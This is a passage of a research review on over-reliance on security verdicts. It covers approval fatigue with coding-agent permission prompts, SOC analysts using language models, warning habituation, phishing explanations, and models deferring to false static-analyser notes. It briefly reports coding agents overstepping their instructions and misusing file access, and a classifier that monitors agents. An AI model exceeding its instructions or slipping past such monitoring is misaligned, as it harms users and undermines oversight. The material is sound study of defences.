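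There is little direct evidence from security work. Bono's trial lasted a single session, so it could not measure a decline, but he found that analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than more senior analysts. He attributes this to practice, since junior analysts spend more of their day on reported phishing. The comparison was not experimental, so the junior analysts may have differed in other ways, such as being quicker to call an email malicious.

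## What happens when verdicts and prompts arrive all day at work?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, but many people answer security questions all day, for years. Programmers who use coding agents are one such group. These AI systems write software and run commands on the programmer's computer, and many ask permission before running a command. The prompt shows the command and asks for a yes or a no, but contains no verdict on whether the command is safe. A programmer who approves it without reading is therefore not following a verdict, but may still trust the agent that proposed the command.

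### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't establish that people have stopped reading. Suppose a careful reader would refuse a share *b* of the prompts, and a user refuses a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the rest. The user's approval rate is then

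1 − *bh* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

A user would have a 97% approval rate if 3% of commands deserved refusal and the user refused exactly those. The rate would be the same if only one command in 1,000 deserved refusal and the user refused 3% of all prompts at random, but nearly every harmful command would run. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

A user can also read a prompt closely and find nothing wrong with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their file access. It gives the example of a routine command that builds a program with a malicious component. The component secretly reads the programmer's login key, but the prompt shows only the build command.

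The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. The figure therefore leaves out many routine commands and probably some of the people who were least willing to read prompts.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of the commands. The same agent produces both, so users' overall trust in it cannot explain the difference. But plans are easier to understand than commands, and a user may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach.

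### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested more directly whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the same commands past its classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The published counts are enough to reconstruct the full result:

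| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' low catch rate is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because a careful reader had a reason to refuse these commands.

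Why so many testers approved is less clear. None of their own code was at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The results don't show whether they skipped the text or read it without taking it in, as some students in the life-support experiments did. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so some of the 143 catches may have had nothing to do with the danger.

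Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison, since it sells the product that contains the classifier. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company wrote that the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

The testers would have added little as a second check after the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed and caught the same 5%, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

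Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, or testers may have learned from experience to expect harmless prompts. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts and knows nothing else might use a standard rule to estimate a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2%, that the next is dangerous. Reading fewer prompts would then be reasonable, at least in a test environment. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

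### Do people read more closely when there are fewer prompts?

If the number of prompts wears people down, removing the routine ones should leave more attention for the rest. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

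Some participants approved or denied every action. For others, a model automatically allowed eight necessary actions and left the remaining ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for them to decide. A third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. The times per prompt below come from dividing the published totals.

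| | Approved every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Seconds per prompt | 7.9 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People may have read prompts no more closely under model review, even though they spent longer on each one. Yan did not measure scrutiny directly, and the difference in time per prompt could come from which prompts each group saw. The model-review group saw ten prompts. The approve-everything group saw the same ten plus eight routine ones, and took 22 seconds longer in total. If both groups spent the same time on the shared prompts, the eight extra prompts took just under three seconds each, which is plausible for a request to look up the travel time to the airport.

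The approval rates don't suggest closer reading either. Yan had told the model-review group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, which gave them a reason to be suspicious. They still approved slightly more of the overreaching actions than people who saw every action, though the difference could be due to chance.

People who wrote their own rules approved two thirds of the overreach prompts they saw. Selection raised that rate, because their "never" rules had already blocked 31 overreach actions that they would presumably have refused. Counting those actions and 15 more that ran automatically under "allow" rules, 60% of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Selection therefore explains only part of the gap. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and may have felt that this was already a precaution,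 but Yan's data cannot identify why they approved more. Of the 35 rule writers, 19 joined after random assignment had ended, although the 16 who joined earlier gave a similar result.

Many of these approvals were probably deliberate. Among people who saw every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. They also approved 94% of the necessary actions. People who clicked without reading would not have distinguished between actions this well. Some participants may have thought the $12 travel insurance was a good idea because the money was imaginary. The session took about 11 minutes and had at most 18 prompts, so it is weak evidence about the fatigue that might set in after 50 prompts.

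### Analysts who consult a language model

Analysts in a security operations centre face a similar volume of decisions as they sort alerts from an organisation's detection systems and decide which ones need investigation. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined how 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors its clients' networks, used OpenAI's GPT-4 language model during this work. The analysts volunteered for the trial and sent 3,090 queries over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024.

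About 31% of the queries were about commands, most often what a particular command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing or editing text, and 11% were about code. Most conversations ended within three questions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, an article by the Australian research agency behind the work, adds that analysts preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions.

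The set-up made that outcome likely. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and the rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so it was poorly placed to judge an alert. An explanation can also leave an analyst with little to decide, for example if it shows that a command tries to log in without a password. Singh and colleagues describe replies that inferred the purpose of a command and pointed out suspicious behaviour.

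The researchers did not systematically analyse the model's replies and did not compare them with the analysts' decisions on the alerts, so the log shows what analysts asked but not whether they checked the answers. Use was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model only lightly, but the most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers excluded the heaviest users.

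Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, were able to compare an AI system's output with what analysts filed. They built an AI companion for a university's security operations centre that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets, though three of them handled 100 of these. They reused at least part of the draft on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. The published totals also show which verdicts they changed:

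| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 28 |
| Malicious | 30 | 8 |

The analysts did not change a single "benign" verdict. This resembles the deference to "non-malicious" verdicts in the Microsoft trial, but the "benign" verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless. Nobody checked them independently. The changes to the "uncertain" verdicts do suggest that analysts used their own judgement. They closed 15 alerts of the same kind as benign because they knew that students on the network often ran the software that had triggered them.

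The companion handled only three tickets in its first four weeks because analysts did not want to rely on its written account of what other security services had found. After Banstola and colleagues added screenshots from those services, analysts used it on 105 tickets in about nine weeks. The screenshots let them confirm a finding without repeating the search, so the effort of checking had probably limited their use of the tool. However, the screenshots may also have raised trust in its findings, and the records are not enough to separate the two effects.

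### What practitioners say about over-reliance

Interviews can reveal beliefs that logs do not record. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers, about language models in security operations. Participants rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks the researchers presented. A few admitted they did not always verify a model's output.

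They attributed over-reliance to both trust and effort. The explanations based on trust were that growing confidence turns into uncritical acceptance, that wrong answers can come with persuasive explanations, and that junior analysts believe automated suggestions because they lack expertise. Those based on effort were time pressure and exhaustion. They also thought that constant use weakens people's ability to check independently, and that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

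One manager described how these causes could work together. People come to trust the model because it works in daily life, and eventually "they skip the review, because it's easier". As they keep skipping it, the model makes more of the decisions without anyone noticing. This resembles the loop that Manzey and colleagues proposed, but the manager was warning of a danger, not reporting something that had happened.

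Interviewees can also be wrong about why they skip checks, and Thurner and colleagues warn that some may have overstated how thoroughly they verify answers. A busy analyst may find it easier to blame the workload than to admit believing the model too readily. Logs don't depend on what analysts say about themselves, but they don't show whether an analyst believed the model. CSIRO plans to compare two years of logs with analysts' own accounts, which could at least show where the two differ.

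### Habituation to repeated warnings

People also respond less to a warning simply because they have seen it many times. This is called habituation. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes its counterpart in the brain, repetition suppression, in which the neural response to something weakens with repetition.

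Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed this process over a five-day working week. They showed people repeated warnings while tracking their eye movements and measuring brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). A summary of the work quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) explains that both brain activity and the number of times people's eyes settled on the warnings fell quickly within a session. Attention partly recovered by the next day, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. (The article's title goes too far, because a weaker response does not mean that people perceived nothing.)

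Trust does not easily explain the overnight recovery. A night without warnings gave people no new information about the warnings' accuracy, yet they paid more attention to them the next morning. The decline in eye movements is harder to interpret, because people need less time to recognise a message they have already read.

Behaviour also changed in a separate field experiment by Vance and colleagues, where people heeded permission warnings substantially less often by the end of three weeks. The decline was slower when the warnings' appearance varied. Some of the decline may reflect learning, since a person who ignores several warnings without harm has a reason to ignore the next.

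Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The researchers argue that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A clerk who dismisses calendar reminders and software updates all morning may therefore pay less attention to a phishing banner in the afternoon, even if the mail filter has never raised a false alarm.

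### When real threats are rare

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, an analyst who handles 200 alerts a day would meet a real attack about once in 50 working days. Ndichu and colleagues say analysts cope with such streams by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity, or relying too heavily on the severity scores that tools assign.

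The tendency to miss rare targets, which may have caused some of the missed attacks in the Microsoft trial, also occurs with email. In 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested this prevalence effect with a simulated office job. Each participant handled 300 emails, and 1%, 5% or 20% of them (about 3, 15 or 60) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant saw so few attacks at that rate that the results are more reliable for the average than for any individual.

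Part of this effect may be reasonable, because a person should want stronger evidence before reporting an email when malicious emails are rare. But people who seldom find anything may also stop searching too soon, even if their trust in a tool hasn't changed. Rarity may also have contributed to the result of Anthropic's test, since each tester encountered only one planted command in a whole session.

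Sawyer and Hancock described a paradox that follows from this: the more attacks automation removes, the more likely people are to miss one that remains. A better filter can still make an office safer. Suppose that 50 phishing emails a month reach a clerk who catches 60% of them, so 20 succeed. A new filter stops 40 of the 50, and the clerk, who now sees attacks much less often, catches only 40% of the remaining ten, so six succeed. A manager who looked only at the clerk's detection rate would miss this improvement and conclude that the clerk had become careless.

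## Do explanations make people check, or persuade them?

Many security tools give a reason with each verdict. The reason can lead a person to inspect a piece of evidence, such as the address behind a link. It can also make the verdict more convincing, so that the person accepts it without checking. Both effects lead to more correct decisions when the tool is right, but when it is wrong, only a person who inspects the evidence has much chance of noticing.

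The two effects change different terms in the checking rule, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *m*. A reason that shows a clerk where to look lowers *c*, the effort of checking, and may raise *d*, the chance that a check reveals an error. A convincing reason lowers the clerk's estimate of *p*, the chance that the verdict is wrong, even if the verdict is no more accurate. The same reason can do both, so the clerk may skip a check even though the reason made it easier.

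### A reason that a clerk can check in seconds

If a banner above an invoice reads "this email shows signs of fraud" without naming any, the clerk can test it only by examining the sender, links, wording and bank details, which is the whole job of judging the email. Even if the clerk finds nothing, the warning could still be right, because the clerk might have missed a sign.

Now suppose the banner reads "this link goes to a domain registered yesterday". A domain is a site's name, such as example.com, and public records called WHOIS list when its owner registered it. If the banner links to the record, the clerk can confirm the date in seconds. *Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes SmishX, a tool for text messages that collects this record because attackers often register new domains. Some reasons need no lookup. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025)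 presents a phishing detector that compares the identity a sender claims with the address the email came from. In one example, it warns that the sender claims to be a computer security conference but uses a non-official address, which the recipient can see at the top of the message.

Confirming a reason is different from confirming the verdict, since honest firms register new domains too. Suppose that 2% of the emails with links in a mailbox are phishing, and that 30% of the phishing emails but only 0.1% of the legitimate ones link to a domain less than a week old. Once the clerk has confirmed that the domain is new, the chance of phishing is

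(0.02 × 0.3) / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 86%.

If the tool instead calls an email safe because "this domain dates from 2009", the clerk can confirm that just as quickly, but the chance of phishing falls only from 2% to 1.4%, because most phishing emails in this example also use older domains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method. The claimed identity and the address also match when a fraudster has taken over a supplier's real account. A true, easily checked reason for an all-clear can therefore reassure a clerk far more than it should.

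### When a reason makes checking cheaper

The best-developed account of when explanations help comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Most earlier experiments had found that explanations either did not change or increased over-reliance, meaning agreement with an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the explanations in those experiments saved people too little work. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question took about as much effort as reading the passage. In their view, people weigh the effort and rewards of engaging with a task against those of accepting the AI's answer, and an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task alone.

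They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and that path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In easy and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, although the researchers had predicted a benefit in the medium ones. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. If the reported estimate of 1.74 is in log-odds, as the size of some related estimates suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times higher without the path (95% interval roughly 2.4 to 16). Participants who received the same path in words ("left, up, right")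 accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the drawing, and about as many as those who received no explanation. The words contained the same information, but people had to trace each step through the maze to use them.

In a further experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last of the five experiments, 76 people valued explanations more when they were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

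Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results by never stating how accurate the AI was, calling its answers "suggestions", and giving no feedback after the training rounds. This makes effort a plausible explanation for the results but does not rule out trust. A line through a wall makes an AI look incompetent, so people who noticed one may have trusted the next suggestion less. Trust could also help explain the effect of the bonus, since higher stakes give anyone with some doubt about a tool more reason to check it. The researchers mainly measured people's final answers and inferred from them that people had verified the path.

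The mazes also differ from email in a way that matters more for security tools, because an explanation of a maze path can mark the program's mistake. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. But a program that can mark its own illegal moves could avoid them. A phishing detector that clears a fraudulent invoice has usually found nothing wrong with it, so its explanation contains no similar sign of the mistake.

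### Reasons inside phishing warnings

Cau and colleagues tested explanations on 750 people who believed they were trying out a new email program. The inbox held 14 emails, two of them phishing. When participants clicked a link in a phishing email, or in one genuine email that the system wrongly treated as phishing, they saw a warning that gave a reason. Experts wrote the reasons shown to 150 participants, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 wrote those shown to the rest. Half of the models' warnings named a suspicious feature of the email. The others were counterfactual, describing how the email would have to differ for the system to classify it as safe.

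The models' warnings protected people about as well as the experts'. Claude's feature-based explanations had the lowest rate of people continuing to a phishing site, at 7.5%, compared with 14.6% for Llama's, though that difference could be due to chance. Cau and colleagues point out that a good warning should also let people recognise a false alarm, so more of them should continue when the email is genuine.

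| Reasons written by language models | Continued to a phishing site | Continued to the genuine site |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious feature | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

People went past correct and incorrect warnings at similar rates. They seem to have treated the warnings as a general signal to stop and got little help from them in judging whether a particular warning was right. Only one of the emails was genuine, so the comparison may also reflect how suspicious that email looked. The feature-based reason given for its warning was that a link's visible text did not match its destination. The destination was legitimate, but anyone who checked would have found the mismatch, and would then have needed to recognise the address as genuine to see that the warning was wrong.

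Every participant who saw a warning also saw a reason for it, so this experiment cannot measure the effect of giving reasons. Cau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same procedure, in which reasons reduced the rate of continuing to phishing sites from 20.8% to 11.8%. That is a substantial benefit, but the reasons could have produced it by frightening people without leading them to check anything.

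The software recorded when participants hovered over a link, which reveals its address, but the researchers compared the warnings by clicks and ratings. The closest evidence on whether people inspected anything comes from a question about their first reaction. In each group of 150, between 11 and 23 answers mentioned checking further, while 73 to 91 mentioned a sense of threat. Checking was least common with the models' feature-based reasons, the ones that name something to inspect. Participants who avoided the link after reading Claude's warnings often recalled details from them, and Cau and colleagues take this as evidence that the content influenced the decision. It probably did, but someone who believed the reason without checking it would recall the same details.

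Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. People found Llama's warnings easier to understand than the experts' warnings, but were no less likely to continue after seeing them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what people did after a warning, but much weaker evidence of whether trust or their own inspection explains it.

*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* studied this question by varying whether the reasons were correct. Participants judged emails with and without guidance. One group received generic tips, another received accurate advice based on features of the particular email, and a third received similar advice with the kind of mistakes an automated system makes. The paper reports that specific advice worked better than generic advice, but that errors in it could lower accuracy. Saka (2024) writes in *Phishing User Guidance*, a summary of the work, that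 wrong advice sometimes misled people.

Wrong advice made participants less accurate, which suggests that some accepted it without checking, or checked it and could not tell that it was wrong. The study's measures of accuracy and confidence cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Confidence in an answer is also different from trust in the advice, since a participant may be confident because they examined the email closely.

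### True reasons for a wrong verdict

An automated tool can give true reasons for a wrong verdict. In *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) gave 140 people a chatbot to consult about four emails, while another 155 worked alone. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, and the researchers chose two emails that it misjudged. One was a job offer with unrealistic pay and no identifiable company. The chatbot classified it as legitimate because of its professional tone, unsubscribe link and lack of urgent language. A reader can confirm in seconds that the link is there, but the email is still spam. Morales Flores and colleagues conclude that the chatbot may not improve the judgement of knowledgeable users, and that people tended to hand the task over to it.

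In *Sage Advice?*, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021) varied how much explanation people received. They asked 200 people to sort 80 emails into spam and harmless mail with the help of a model. Participants saw the model's verdict alone, or with three or seven features that had influenced it, such as whether the email contained a link or implied urgency. To introduce an error, the researchers reversed the verdict but kept the features the same.

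Showing people more features did not make them more accurate overall, and they took longer with a table of seven features than with no explanation. When the model missed a spam email, people were more likely to agree with it if they saw more features, especially if the model was usually right. The extra features seem to have made the misses more convincing. However, each person who used the more accurate model saw only five misses, one with each type of display, so this pattern is based on few decisions per person.

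The experiment is unusual in recording both trust and decision time, a rough measure of scrutiny. People who trusted the model less took longer to decide, which Stites and colleagues interpret as time spent evaluating the evidence. If so, lower trust went with more checking, as the trust account predicts. Yet these people were no less likely to follow the model's verdict. The experiment did not manipulate trust, so the slower participants may simply have been more cautious by temperament. Decision time is also an ambiguous measure, because a person can spend it reading the model's explanation without considering whether the verdict fits the email.

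### How readily people drop a correct suspicion

SmishX's users had to answer before they saw the AI's verdict and reasons, so Wang and colleagues could see who changed their mind. In the main experiment, 125 people judged ten text messages, all of which the AI classified correctly. The participants' accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8% after seeing the AI's output. Another 50 people judged the same messages plus one phishing message that the researchers had crafted until the AI mistook it for legitimate. Of the 24 who had correctly called that message phishing, 18 switched to "legitimate" after reading the explanation.

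The table compares this with the cases where the AI was right. For those cases, the last column is an estimate based on the change in accuracy, assuming nobody switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| AI's verdict | Initially disagreed | Disagreements given up |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "phishing" | 17% | 83% |
| Correct "legitimate" | 41% | 72% |
| Wrong "legitimate" | 48% | 75% |

People gave up a justified suspicion about as readily as an unjustified one. The AI's reasons moved them towards its verdict but apparently did not help them tell a correct all-clear from a wrong one. The result comes from a single message and 24 people, so the true rate at which people give up their suspicion after a wrong verdict could plausibly be between about 55% and 88%.

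Participants had little opportunity to check the links themselves, because the researchers had masked parts of them and asked participants not to visit any, for their own safety. Participants could open a detailed report with more of the analysis and a picture of the web page behind the link, but 97 of the 125 people in the main experiment never opened it. Even so, 85 of the 125 wanted the tool to keep the report. One who did read it wrote that the screenshots "made it easier to trust AI". Evidence can evidently reassure people as well as help them check, and some users may be reassured just by knowing it is there.

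Participants may have been sensible to leave the report closed, since the short explanation already gave the main reasons and the AI had made no mistakes. The experiment also had no group that saw verdicts without reasons, so a verdict of "legitimate" alone might have changed just as many minds.

Unlike most of these experiments, Wang and colleagues' recorded both trust and whether people opened the report. Trust rose from 3.50 to 4.26 out of five, but the first rating was for AI in general and the second was for this tool. People who trusted AI more at the outset did not improve significantly more. Because the AI was always right in that experiment, improving meant switching to its answer, so this result doesn't support the idea that prior trust determined who followed it. However, trust in AI in general is a crude measure of trust in a particular tool, so the experiment may have missed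 a real link.

### Reasons that work through the adviser

In an experiment with 465 participants, some people judged phishing emails without an aid, while others had one that appeared as a human, an AI or plain text, with or without reasons for its decisions. Having an aid helped whether it appeared to be a human or an AI, but reasons helped only when it appeared human. This suggests that part of a reason's effect depends on how people regard its source, which should matter little if reasons help only by directing people to evidence. Feedback on participants' answers increased trust in every kind of aid. Trust and decisions responded to different changes, as in the naval task, where reasons raised reported trust but hardly changed agreement with the aid. Because the phishing experiment did not record what people inspected, it cannot show whether reasons from the human-looking aid led them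 to look harder or simply to believe more.

Inspecting emails seems to help people classify them. In *Lending a Hand*, Schiller, Scheidt and colleagues (2026) had 453 people classify emails with various support systems or with none. The systems made no significant difference to accuracy, and one that used tooltips, small boxes that appear beside an item, did slightly worse than the others. People still liked the systems and found them helpful, so a favourable rating is poor evidence that an explanation improves decisions. Hovering over links and using context such as the contact list had stronger effects on how people classified the emails. But participants chose whether to hover, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (2019) comes closer to changing inspection directly, because it tested warnings placed next to the suspicious link.

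Some explanations describe how a tool works in general and give people nothing to check in a particular email. Schuetz, Steelman and Syler found that people want to understand how an anti-phishing tool works as well as to know that it is accurate. According to the University of Arkansas, users relied on the tools too little even when the researchers raised the tools' accuracy to 100%. A summary of the university's account attributes much of people's dependence on a tool to trust. Like the findings on accuracy and alert frequency, these results cover reliance and trust but don't separately measure how closely people examined the emails, so they cannot show whether people who relied more also checked less.

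Knowing how a mail filter works would most obviously affect how much people trust it, but it could also change what they check. If a clerk learns that the filter examines links and sender addresses but has no record of suppliers' bank details, the clerk has a reason to stop rereading the address and instead compare the account number on an invoice with the one on an earlier invoice.

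## Do AI models defer to security tools in the same way?

Developers use language models to audit code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. They may give the model notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Like the clerk or the analyst, the model can then examine the code or rely on the notes.

Liu and Gao tested how models treat false notes of this kind. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program. Each pair had a vulnerable function and its patched version, so an ideal auditor would flag the first and clear the second. In one pair, the patch made the function reject identification numbers outside 0 to 255 before using them to access memory. The study covered 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations from four vendors, though no configuration audited every function under every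 condition.

The analyser's notes concerned risky operations, such as reading from a numbered position in memory. An assurance listed the checks that protected the operation, and an alarm named a check that was missing. These are roughly "safe" and "malicious" verdicts on a single operation, except that the model can test each one against the code in front of it. There were six conditions:

| Notes the model received | Functions |
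|---|---|
| None | Both versions |
| Every note from the analyser, all true | Both versions |
| True notes about the operations that the patch concerned | Both versions |
| True notes about other operations | Both versions |
| False assurance that the missing check exists | Vulnerable version |
| False alarm that the check added by the patch is missing | Patched version |

Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations. Any note about the flawed operation, true or false, draws attention to it, so comparing false notes with no notes would have mixed this effect with the effect of the falsehood.

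### False assurances did more damage than false alarms

True notes barely helped. When the models received all of them, accuracy rose by two percentage points, which is compatible with no change. The effect of false notes depended on their direction, as the results for the first four configurations illustrate:

| Model | Vulnerable functions detected: true notes | With false assurance | Patched functions cleared: true notes | With false alarm |
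|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances significantly lowered detection, by 13 to 19 points, in four of seven models that Liu and Gao tested later. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They raised it for deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash, apparently because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

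Some of the drop in detection with false notes may come from losing a correct warning, and the rest from the false assurance itself. In a vulnerable function, the true notes contain a warning that a check is missing, which the false notes replace with an assurance. For deepseek-chat, true notes about the relevant operations raised detection by about six points over no notes. That gain could be due to chance, but if it is real, losing the warning would account for roughly half of the 11-point drop.

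Accuracy also depends on how readily a model flags code in general. A model that flags nearly everything will detect most vulnerable functions whatever the notes contain. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

*A* = [*P*(safe | false assurance) − *P*(safe | true notes)] − [*P*(vulnerable | false alarm) − *P*(vulnerable | true notes)]

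The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second patched ones. If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, *A* would be zero. In the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was 0.16 after rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Liu and Gao fixed this hypothesis and the analysis before running the seven models, which makes the result more convincing than the result from the first four alone.

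A model's leaning toward one verdict still partly affects this measure. With true notes, qwen-plus flagged 88% of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 31% of the patched ones, so false assurances could mislead it on nearly three times as large a share of functions as false alarms could. For deepseek-chat the two shares were similar, yet only the false assurances misled it.

### Most false assurances went unchallenged

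In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. These figures come from a word-matching rule that misses some disputes, but two AI annotators who read a sample of answers found a gap in the same direction. The two exceptions were qwen-plus and kimi-k2.6, which disputed false assurances at least as often as false alarms.

It may be harder to establish that a check is missing than that one exists. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat, in separate requests, to check each note against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So during the audits, the model had mostly failed to check assurances it could refute. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap, because many functions contained several false notes. Among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false note in 48 of the patched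 functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

In the same test, deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the true alarms when asked to check, compared with 2% of the true assurances. Some of its success against false alarms may therefore reflect a general tendency to reject alarms, which would be a serious weakness in a model used to sort real alarms.

### Instructions to be careful and separate checks

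Liu and Gao then tried to make the models question assurances. The most promising instruction reworded each assurance as a claim to verify, and raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On new functions, however, detection rose from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note helped less. Printing the line of code that a note cited did not help, even when that line contradicted the note.

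Removing all assurances did not help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true. In another approach, the model reached a verdict before it saw the notes, as some designers ask people to do. This made true notes more useful but did little against false assurances.

The best remedy had the model check each note against the code in one request and do the audit in a second, which listed the refuted notes as contradicted by the code. In a final test on 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate when the notes gave false assurances from 54% to 66% (*p* = .002), with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant. In an earlier comparison, withholding the refuted notes helped less than listing them.

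Reduced deference probably doesn't explain the whole 12-point gain, since false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's score on these functions by only about six points. The model can also learn from a refuted assurance which check is missing, and the missing check is often the vulnerability itself.

Yang, Song and colleagues had slightly more success with instructions in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026). They altered the results that AI agents received from a web search, a second AI model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. Telling the agents to verify conflicting results with further tool use reduced the share of wrong results that reached the final answer by four to ten percentage points, depending on the tool. Even with this instruction, 70% of the wrong search results reached the final answer.

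### Models that check and follow anyway

In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, 14 models repeated 68.0% of wrong search results, 40.1% of wrong claims in summaries and 35.5% of wrong calculations. Some of this is unavoidable, because agents use tools to find out things they don't know. But the models also repeated a third of the wrong calculations in problems they usually solved correctly without the tool.

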